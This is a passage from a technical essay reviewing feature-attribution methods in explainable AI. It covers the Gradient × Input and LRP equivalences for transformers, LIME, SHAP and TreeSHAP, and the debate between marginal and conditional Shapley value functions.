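The equivalences had a more practical use in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide their inputs by a measure of the inputs' spread. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer leaves its output essentially unchanged, so the products of input and derivative sum to about zero and the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) builds on the view of Gradient × Input as a form of LRP and fixes this loss of relevance by treating the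 divisor as a constant during differentiation. It also treats the weights in attention layers, which control how information from different words is combined, as constants. To implement this, a programmer adds a few calls to `detach()` and then runs ordinary Gradient × Input.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this too is Gradient × Input with an altered derivative, here half the usual one. With a zero baseline, the equal split is the same as the one Shrikumar and colleagues proposed for DeepLIFT in 2016. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) still uses the Gradient × Input form of ε-LRP for efficiency.

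Not all later research made use of the equivalences. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested nine existing methods on simple networks for seven tabular datasets. They ran Gradient × Input and LRP separately, and the two had identical error scores on six of the seven datasets. The paper also describes a weakness that these methods share. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, all four of Ancona and colleagues' gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero, although the second feature suppresses the effect of the first. Dejl and colleagues designed CAFE to report such conflicts.

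### How the episode does on the five tests

Ancona and colleagues proposed no attribution method of their own, but they wrote LRP as Gradient × Input with altered derivatives, and several research groups have since used that form to implement LRP for transformers. Because of these implementations, their work passes the test of leading to new methods, though late, and part of the credit belongs to the two proofs from 2016.

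The clearest confirmed prediction is that DeepLIFT would converge if it did not mix positive and negative relevance. This prediction came from Sixt and colleagues' common matrix analysis, not from the modified chain rule, and it is the best evidence from this period that analysing several methods together can produce new knowledge. Proposition 4 is also an impossibility result, but a modest one, because it follows almost directly from giving each feature a single number.

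Unification also exposed errors. Writing LRP with the ratio $f(z)/z$ makes its problem with sigmoid units easy to see, and Sixt and colleagues found a flaw in methods that people were using on medical images. However, Adebayo and colleagues discovered the failure of Guided Backpropagation by experiment, without a unifying framework.

Unification has a weaker record on evaluation. Sensitivity-$n$ distinguished methods that find single important features from those that capture joint effects, and others adopted it. But the sanity checks and ROAR, which changed more minds, did not depend on any unification.

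Results did transfer between methods on a small scale. Adebayo and colleagues could explain the lingering outlines for several methods with one experiment, and Sixt and colleagues could exempt LRP's basic rule from their criticism without a separate proof. Both arguments needed only the equivalence with Gradient × Input, most of which had already been published by 2016.

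## 2016–2020: SHAP joins six methods under the Shapley value

The modified chain rule applies only to methods that use a neural network's internals, whereas perturbation methods treat the model as a black box. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a short workshop paper, proposed one scheme for both kinds of method, based on the Shapley value. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) expanded the theory, added experiments and named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

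### Explaining a prediction with a simpler model

Their starting point was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had just introduced. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the way the complicated model behaves near that input. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts are present. LIME then removes random selections of parts, runs the model $f$ on each altered input $z$, and looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

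$$\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original input $x$ grows, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In practice $g$ is a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients, and those coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the high accuracy came partly from an accidental pattern in the message headers.

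Lundberg and Lee noticed that other methods could be written with the same kind of simple model. They defined an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's attribution. A separate function $h_x$ turns $z'$ back into something the model can process, so it determines what "missing" means. They fitted six existing methods to this form.

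| Method | What happens to a missing feature | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Word removed or image patch greyed out | Weighted linear regression |
| DeepLIFT | Set to its baseline value | Backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Set to zero | Backward pass |
| Shapley regression values | Left out, and the model retrained | Shapley formula |
| Shapley sampling values | Averaged over training data | Shapley formula, estimated from samples |
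| Quantitative input influence | Averaged in nearly the same way | Shapley formula, estimated from samples |

LIME fits exactly, because its explanation is a linear model. For DeepLIFT, $\phi_0$ is the output at the baseline and the $\phi_i$ are DeepLIFT's own scores, which sum to the output minus $\phi_0$. Layer-wise relevance propagation also fits because, as Shrikumar and colleagues observed, it equals DeepLIFT with every baseline activation set to zero. The other three methods already used Shapley values.

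Belonging to this class means very little, because any method that gives each feature a number can use those numbers as the $\phi_i$. Only LIME fits $g$ to the model's outputs. The other five methods compute their scores in other ways, and $g$ is just notation for them. The conditions that Lundberg and Lee went on to impose give the scheme its content.

### Three properties and a missing fourth

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties.

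- *Local accuracy* is their name for completeness: $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x'_i$, where $x'$ records which features the original input contains.
- *Missingness* gives a score of zero to any feature that the original input already lacks.
- *Consistency* compares two models. If feature $i$ adds at least as much to every set of features in the second model as in the first, its score in the second model must be at least as high.

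Their Theorem 1 states that only one additive method has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

They illustrated the formula with a sickness score. A patient with a fever or a cough, but not both, scores 5. A patient with both scores 2, and a patient with neither scores 0. The formula divides the score of 2 between the symptoms by averaging each symptom's effect over the two possible orders. If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it to 2, so fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. If cough comes first, the numbers are reversed. Each symptom's average is $(5-3)/2=1$, and the two averages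 sum to 2.

As printed, though, Theorem 1 is false, as the same example shows. A rule that always adds fever first and never averages gives fever 5 and cough −3. The scores still sum to 2, and the rule is consistent, because a symptom that adds more to every set adds more to the one set the rule uses. But the rule is not the Shapley value, and it gives two interchangeable symptoms different scores.

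Such rules are excluded by symmetry, which requires two features that add the same amount to every set to get the same score. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry in 2016 but dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency implied it. Fisher showed in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that any weighted average over orders has the three remaining properties. Unequal weights may be useful. Doctors almost always examine an injured arm before X-raying it, and the examination adds little once they have seen the X-ray. A method that gives half its weight to the order with the X-ray first can therefore understate what the examination contributes in practice.

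Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, traces the mistake to a step of the proof that swaps two features. The swap is valid only if the method is already symmetric. Van Batenburg also had to reword the properties for inputs that lack some features from the start, and proved the corrected theorem in full. Lecture slides by Lee (2022) include symmetry among the axioms. The correction doesn't change SHAP values, but it undermines Lundberg and Lee's conclusion from the theorem that every method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, because the fever-first rule violates neither.

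### A regression that returns Shapley values

LIME's distance weights and complexity penalty were reasonable guesses, and with them the regression does not return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee looked for choices that would. Their Theorem 2 gives the answer: keep the squared error, drop the penalty, and weight each set of features by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. This is the Shapley kernel. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly on both.

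For the sickness score, $M=2$ and each single symptom gets a weight of ½. The infinite weights require $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=2$, so what remains is to minimise

$$½(5-\phi_1)^2+½(5-\phi_2)^2$$

under that condition. The minimum is at $\phi_1=\phi_2=1$, as before.

An ordinary regression that weights all four cases equally has an intercept of 2 and slopes of 1 and 1. For a patient with both symptoms, it predicts a score of 4, but the actual score is 2. The slopes still equal the Shapley values, but this is guaranteed only with two features. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with an all-zero baseline, ordinary regression gives each feature a slope of ¼, while each Shapley value is ⅓.

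LIME's kind of weighting can change the answer more drastically. If the case with both symptoms has a weight of 1, each case with one symptom removed has ½, and the case with neither has ¼, both slopes are −⅓. The negative sign makes sense, because removing just one symptom from this patient would raise the score from 2 to 5. As the weights concentrate around the patient, the slopes approach −3.

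The Shapley kernel, by contrast, gives a set with only one feature present the same weight as a set with only one feature missing, and gives both far more weight than sets of middling size. With 15 features, a set of one or 14 has 1,716 times the weight of a set of seven or eight. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explanation that was accurate near the input. Using the Shapley kernel largely gives this up in order to divide among the features the whole difference in the model's output between "all missing" and "all present". I therefore don't read Theorem 2 as proof that LIME was a clumsy attempt at Shapley values.

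The two methods answer different questions about the same model.

A proof of the theorem, which *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) sketches, starts from an equivalent form of the kernel. Apart from a constant, the weight of a set of size $k$ is $1/\binom{M-2}{k-1}$, and $\binom{M-2}{k-1}$ is the number of sets of that size that contain feature $i$ but not feature $j$. Setting the derivatives of the weighted error to zero, with the sum of the scores fixed, and subtracting the equation for $j$ from the equation for $i$ gives

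$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})}{\binom{M-2}{|T|}}.$$

The Shapley formula gives exactly the same differences. Since both sets of scores also have the same sum, they must be identical.

Another example from the 2017 paper illustrates the formula. Three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and a group earns its highest score in dollars, so the three together earn $5. Replacing the second man with the first raises the profit by $1 whether or not the third man is present, so $\phi_1-\phi_2=½(1+1)=1$. Replacing the third man with the second raises it by $4 if the first man is absent and by $0 if he is present, so $\phi_2-\phi_3=½(4+0)=2$. Since the payouts must sum to $5, they are $3, $2 and $0.

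### What was already known

Most of this mathematics was decades old. Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953, and in 1985 Peyton Young proved that it is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and monotonic. SHAP's local accuracy and consistency are efficiency and monotonicity under new names. Charnes and colleagues had published a parallel formulation of the regression in econometrics in 1988. Lundberg and Lee report in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper. Game theorists had fitted additive models to games with several different weightings, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recounts, and some of these also lead to recognisable values.

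Statisticians had been using the Shapley value for years too. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) used it to compare the importance of correlated predictors in a regression. Chevan and Sutherland had already proposed the same method in 1991 without recognising it as the Shapley value, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later.

The closest predecessor to SHAP is *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which used Shapley values to explain single predictions of any classifier. It used sampling to avoid running the model on every possible set of features. A table in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations* (2024) compares how early Shapley methods removed a feature. A 2009 version by Štrumbelj and colleagues retrained the model without the feature, and the 2010 version replaced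 it with values drawn uniformly. In 2016 Datta and colleagues published quantitative input influence, which drew replacement values from the data separately for each feature.

Lundberg and Lee acknowledged this debt in their 2016 paper, where they described their work as an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method that can "unify and justify" other approaches. Their theoretical contribution was to link Shapley values to LIME and DeepLIFT, whose inventors had not used game theory. This link let researchers use a result about dividing profits to criticise and change machine learning methods.

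### Three new algorithms

Kernel SHAP applies Theorem 2 by drawing sets of features, running the model on each, and fitting the weighted regression. Every run helps to estimate all the scores at once, whereas the older sampling method estimates each feature's score separately. Ideally $v(S)$ is the expected output given the known features, but Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent to make this easier to compute.

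Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times for each number of model runs. Kernel SHAP came close to the true Shapley values with fewer runs than sampling needed, especially when they added a penalty that favours sparse solutions. LIME often settled on different values. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME's kernel even reversed the direction of some estimated effects on the tree that used all its features. The results are good evidence of Kernel SHAP's efficiency, though they come from only two small models. LIME's distance from the Shapley values counts as an error only if those values are the goal.

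Max SHAP computes exact Shapley values for a function that returns the largest of its $M$ inputs, in a number of steps proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$. A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2017) found an error in the draft. With inputs of 10 and 6 and baselines of 9 and 0, the second input can never affect the maximum, so its score should be 0, but the draft algorithm gave it 3. Lundberg and Lee corrected this before publication.

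Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT. It computes Shapley values for each small component of a network, where exact values take little computation, and divides each one by the input's distance from its average to get a multiplier. It then passes the multipliers backwards through the network, as DeepLIFT does. The result only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network, because the multipliers treat each component as if it were linear, but the method replaces some of DeepLIFT's hand-picked rules with derived ones. A new version of DeepLIFT, released almost immediately, used the idea to match Shapley values more closely. The NIPS reviewer counted it in the paper's favour that an early draft had already led to an improvement in someone else's method.

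Lundberg and Lee tested the new DeepLIFT on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used each method to choose 20% of an image's pixels to mask, aiming to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log odds over 20 random images. The new DeepLIFT did better than the old one, which they took as support for approximating Shapley values more closely. The sample is small, and the comparison was slightly uneven because Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of an earlier layer.

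### Agreement with human intuition

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human explanations. They recruited participants online, described the sickness score to 30 of them and the profit-sharing story to 52, and asked them to divide the credit. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee stated their assumption that good explanations should match those of people who understand the model.

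This agreement hardly shows that SHAP is faithful. The two symptoms in the sickness score are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule whose scores sum to 2 must give $(1,1)$, including one that simply splits the output equally. The profit example is more demanding, because an equal split would give the third man a share, but it is about fair pay, the problem Shapley designed his value to solve. The participants also knew everything about both models. When they chose $(1,1)$ over $(-3,-3)$, they were choosing how to summarise the sickness score rather than discovering a fact about it.

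The NIPS reviewer thought the examples were chosen to favour SHAP and offered one where people might disagree with it. Suppose a unit in an image network detects a pattern and outputs zero because the pattern is absent. A person might say that no pixel matters, but SHAP can give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. Dejl and colleagues used a unit that behaves like this, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2)$, to criticise gradient-based methods. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, its output is 0 and the Shapley values are 0.45 and −0.45. Dejl and colleagues would count these scores as an advantage because they show that one feature suppresses the other. Intuitions about credit therefore differ even among researchers, and a survey cannot settle which scores describe the model correctly.

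A partial remedy is to report more than one number per feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) borrowed an interaction index from game theory that separates the features' individual effects from their joint effects. For the sickness score, each symptom has a main effect of 5, and the interaction between them is −8, which the index splits into two halves of −4. The total is again 2. A reader can work out all four possible scores from these numbers, but not from $(1,1)$ alone.

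### Exact values for trees

Kernel SHAP's estimates are noisy and need many runs of the model. Lundberg and his colleagues found a way to avoid estimation for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees, and they are among the most popular models for data in tables.

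At the time, the main way to explain a single prediction from such a model was an unpublished heuristic by Ando Saabas. It follows the input down the tree and credits the feature tested at each step with the resulting change in the expected output. Lundberg and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. In one tree, a patient with both fever and cough has a risk of 80, and everyone else has a risk of 0. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. The tree tests for fever first, then cough. For a patient with both, the first test raises the expected risk from 20 to 40 and the second raises it to 80, so the heuristic credits fever with 20 and cough with 40.

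If we now add 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough, cough becomes more important, so the new tree splits on it first. The average risk becomes 25. Learning that a patient has a cough raises the expected risk to 50, and learning that they also have a fever raises it to 90. The heuristic credits cough with only 25, down from 40, although its effect has grown. But the Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35.

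Writing both methods as averages over feature orders shows the cause. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains that Saabas's heuristic uses only one order, the one in which the tree splits on features. A fixed order would be consistent, as the fever-first rule was, but this order changes when the tree does. In an infinite collection of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, every order would occur equally often, so the heuristic would converge to the Shapley values. In the paper's experiments, the approximation did improve as the number of trees grew.

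Computing Shapley values directly for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and $M$ features takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, because every set of features needs its own pass. The new algorithm, TreeSHAP, sends all the sets down each tree together. At each question, the sets that contain the feature follow the patient's answer, and the others are split between the two branches in proportion to the training data in each. TreeSHAP tracks only the proportion of sets of each size that reach a branch, because the Shapley weights depend only on size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to update the score of every feature on the path.

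If the trees are at most $D$ questions deep, the running time falls to the order of $TLD^2$. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$ and $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The algorithm can handle each tree separately and add up the results because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

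The speed made it practical to compute exact values for every patient and plot thousands of explanations at once. In a model of mortality, for example, Lundberg and colleagues found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. On a dataset of kidney patients, they estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary scores and more than three years for interactions.

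They also surveyed 34 people, most of whom divided the credit in the first fever-and-cough tree equally, as TreeSHAP does, but again any symmetric and complete rule would have done the same. The 2019 paper compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, using three types of model and three datasets, and TreeSHAP consistently outperformed the others. TreeSHAP's inventors designed the benchmark, but its breadth makes it stronger evidence than the surveys.

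### Why SHAP spread

Van Batenburg notes that the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025. In May 2026, a site that tracks Python packages listed 12.3 million downloads of the accompanying library, *shap*, over 30 days. Automated systems make an unknown share of these downloads, so the figure is not a count of users, but it does show that much software depends on the library.

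The Shapley value alone cannot explain SHAP's success, because Štrumbelj and Kononenko had offered Shapley explanations for any classifier seven years earlier. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits them with bringing Shapley values to machine learning but dates their wide adoption to the 2017 paper and the Python library. The paper and the library came out together, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

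Kernel SHAP came directly from the unification. Lundberg and Lee reached its regression by asking how LIME would have to change to produce Shapley values, and learned of the econometric version only later. The unification also led to the revision of DeepLIFT and exposed an error in Saabas's heuristic. It was therefore more than relabelling, even though its definition of the class of methods had little content and its uniqueness theorem was borrowed and misstated.

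TreeSHAP, by contrast, depends on the Shapley formula and the structure of trees, and doesn't require a connection to LIME or DeepLIFT. It also reached practitioners most directly. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presented a first version that already worked with XGBoost, a popular package for building tree models. By 2018, both XGBoost and its rival LightGBM included TreeSHAP. According to Lundberg and colleagues, four of the five most popular models among data scientists involved trees. People using tree models could get exact scores in a fraction of a second, often without installing anything new.

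Fast algorithms and convenient software probably did more than the unification to spread SHAP, although nobody can measure how much each contributed. If Lundberg and his colleagues had presented TreeSHAP only as a faster way to compute an existing kind of explanation, practitioners could still have computed the same scores. But they would have had less reason to choose them, because the main argument for preferring SHAP to its competitors was the claim that only one method has the right properties.

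## 2019–2026: One Shapley formula, many Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee stated that only one method has the right properties "for a given simplified input mapping", so their theorem applies only once somebody has fixed the value function. Different value functions can lead to very different scores, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing among them.

### An approximation that changes the question

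Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation. To find $v(S)$, one averages the model's output over cases in which the features in $S$ have the same values as in the input $x$. This is hard to compute, so Equations 9 to 12 of their paper replace it with easier averages:

$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S,\mathbb E[X_{\bar S}]).$$

Here $X$ is a random case from the data and $\bar S$ is the set of features not in $S$. The first replacement assumes that the features are independent, and the second also assumes that the model is linear. Researchers now call the original average the conditional (or observational) value function and its first replacement the marginal (or interventional) one. The marginal function lets the missing features vary as they do in the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. The two averages are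 equal if the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ however many samples one draws.

Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both have mean 0 and equal 2 in the case we want to explain.

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

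The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional removal uses the fact that $x_2=2$ implies $x_1=2$, so the expected output is 2. Marginal removal lets $x_1$ vary as usual, so the expected output stays at 0. Both sets of scores sum to 2, and each satisfies all of Shapley's axioms for its own $v$.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, classed Kernel SHAP as marginal and TreeSHAP as conditional, based on what each algorithm computes. But a tree that tests only $x_1$ holds no information about $x_2$, so TreeSHAP would give $x_2$ nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reported that Lundberg had told them by email that TreeSHAP implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

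Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley formula one layer at a time. Its attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Deep SHAP gives $(¼,¼,½)$ if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and $(½,¼,¼)$ if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. The Shapley values for the whole function are ⅓ each.

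### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Critics of conditional removal object to the score of 1 for $x_2$, since changing $x_2$ never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom requires such a feature to score zero, and conditional values violate it. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, because Shapley's version of the axiom applies to $v$, not the model $f$. In the conditional column, $x_2$ raises $v$ from 0 to 2 when it joins first, so it contributes to the game.

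Sundararajan and Najmi observed the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, built from data on 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If one of those seven were a feature that a fair model must not use, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

People who care about indirect influence see the same score as an advantage. Suppose $x_2$ is an applicant's race and $x_1$ is a postcode that reveals it. A lending model that uses only the postcode still treats applicants differently by race, and conditional removal can reveal this. Kumar and colleagues trace this view to Adler and colleagues, who measure a feature's information by how well the other features predict it.

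Sparse data raises a more practical objection. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact measurements, every non-empty set of known features matches only this patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets the whole difference in output, so averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Counting near matches as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

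They also claimed that conditional values violate linearity, but this objection is weaker. In their example, $x$ is almost always 1, $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often, and the rare case to explain is $(5,5)$. Feature $y$ gets 22.5 for the model $y^2$, 0 for the model $x$, and only 13.25 for their sum. But the first two numbers were calculated using only the feature in each model's formula. If both features are included each time, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2, which sum to 13.25.

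Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, gave a causal argument for marginal removal. It has three premises:

1. To explain an output is to find out how it depends on the numbers that someone enters into the model.
2. Those numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world. One can enter a different income without changing anybody's income.
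3. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the others unaffected, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that the expected output after setting the inputs in $S$, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with a "do" operator, is

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

This is the marginal value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity, and they were wrong to call it an approximation in their theory. It also implies that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately made it worse.

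The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second and third are hard to dispute. The sides disagree about the first, because someone who asks what a lending model has picked up about race is asking about more than the numbers typed into it. Experiments by Janzing and colleagues do not settle this. They compared both kinds of score with the "true" attribution in linear models, and marginal scores came closer. But they defined the true attribution as a coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

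### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal removal also has a drawback, because it runs the model on impossible cases, such as $x_2=2$ with a different value of $x_1$. This does no harm when $f=x_1$. But the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1-x_2$ give the same output in every case that can occur, and marginal removal gives them the scores $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(4,-2)$, while conditional removal gives all three $(1,1)$. The marginal scores therefore depend on how the model behaves in cases for which it had no training data.

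Kumar and colleagues give the more realistic example of a dataset with an added feature that is the product of two others. When the added feature is missing, marginal removal fills in its value from other cases, and that value is almost never the product of the other two. They conclude that such inputs have little to do with what the model learned from its data.

This weakness also matters for audits. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that SHAP can miss a classifier's racial or gender bias entirely because it relies on unrealistic inputs. A supporter of marginal removal can reply that the scores still correctly describe the whole function, including its behaviour on those inputs. That may be true, but it doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know how the classifier treats real people. Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs in principle, but an audit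 would then depend on estimates of how the features are related.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. With $d$ features, exact conditional values can require $2^d$ distributions, and the scores also depend on which features one includes. For example, if the model is $f=AB$, evaluated at $(1,1)$, and the two features are independent and average zero, each gets ½. If we add $C$, an exact copy of $B$, then $A$ contributes unless it comes first in the ordering, so its score rises to ⅔, and $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. $A$ now looks four times as important as $B$, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Two fairness audits could therefore disagree merely because one included a redundant feature.

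Frye and colleagues proposed using causal knowledge to break such ties by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With conditional removal, the scores in our original example are then $(2,0)$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and $(0,2)$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

### A uniqueness theorem about the model itself

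Sundararajan and Najmi addressed this by stating the axioms for $f$ instead of $v$. Their Baseline Shapley method sets missing features to their values in a baseline $x'$, so $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. By adapting results about cost-sharing, they proved that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, Dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. The first requires that scores not depend on a feature's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. The second, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score.

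This is a real improvement, but it still does not single out one explanation, because choosing a method now means choosing between two plausible axioms. Replacing demand monotonicity with an axiom called proportionality makes integrated gradients the only possible method. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 216. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients into 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the inputs.

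The baseline also remains a free choice, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider useful flexibility. For example, a rejected loan applicant cannot become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's own age ensures that age gets no credit. If no single baseline seems right, one can average over many, but there is more than one way to do so. Suppose two features are always equal, are 0 or 1 equally often, and the model outputs their product. Baselines taken from whole cases have an average output of ½. If one draws each feature separately, as Datta and colleagues did in quantitative input influence, the average is ¼. The scores sum to the model's output minus this average, so at $(1,1)$ they sum to ½ with the first method and ¾ with the second, though both use marginal distributions.

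### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee themselves helped write the main attempt to reconcile the two sides, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The paper argued that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what the explanation is for. It called marginal values true to the model because they credit only features the model uses, and conditional values true to the data because they divide credit among features that carry the same information.

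They tested the first half of this claim on a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, reset as many as ten to their averages in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Ranking by marginal scores produced much larger falls. This was bound to happen, because log odds are linear in a logistic regression and each marginal score equals the fall from resetting that feature. The experiment therefore only illustrates what marginal scores mean. It also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

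For the second half, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. This test was more informative because the correct answer did not come from either value function. But a simpler method worked about as well. They computed marginal scores for Elastic Net, another kind of linear regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training the Elastic Net model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

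Being true to the data does not make scores causal. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a guide on SHAP's documentation site by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, warns against assuming that SHAP can identify what decision makers should change to get a different outcome.

Choosing a Shapley value to fit the question works well for people who know which question they are asking. It does not help an auditor who needs to know both whether a model uses race directly and whether it uses a substitute for race. For the duplicated feature, the auditor can use $(2,0)$ to answer the first question and $(1,1)$ as evidence on the second, and so has reason to report both.

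### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues also raised problems that remain when all features are independent and the value functions agree. One concerns additivity, the axiom that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of their scores. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Dropping additivity allows other rules, including one that divides the total equally among all features that matter at all. But Peyton Young's proof of uniqueness requires monotonicity instead of additivity, so a critic would have to reject monotonicity too.

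Shapley scores can also be uninformative for non-additive models. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that average zero, each feature gets $1/d$ of the output, even if one value is 1,000 and another is 0.001. Kumar and colleagues consider this a failure. The equal split seems defensible if the question is which features are necessary for the output, because replacing any one of them with its average makes the product zero.

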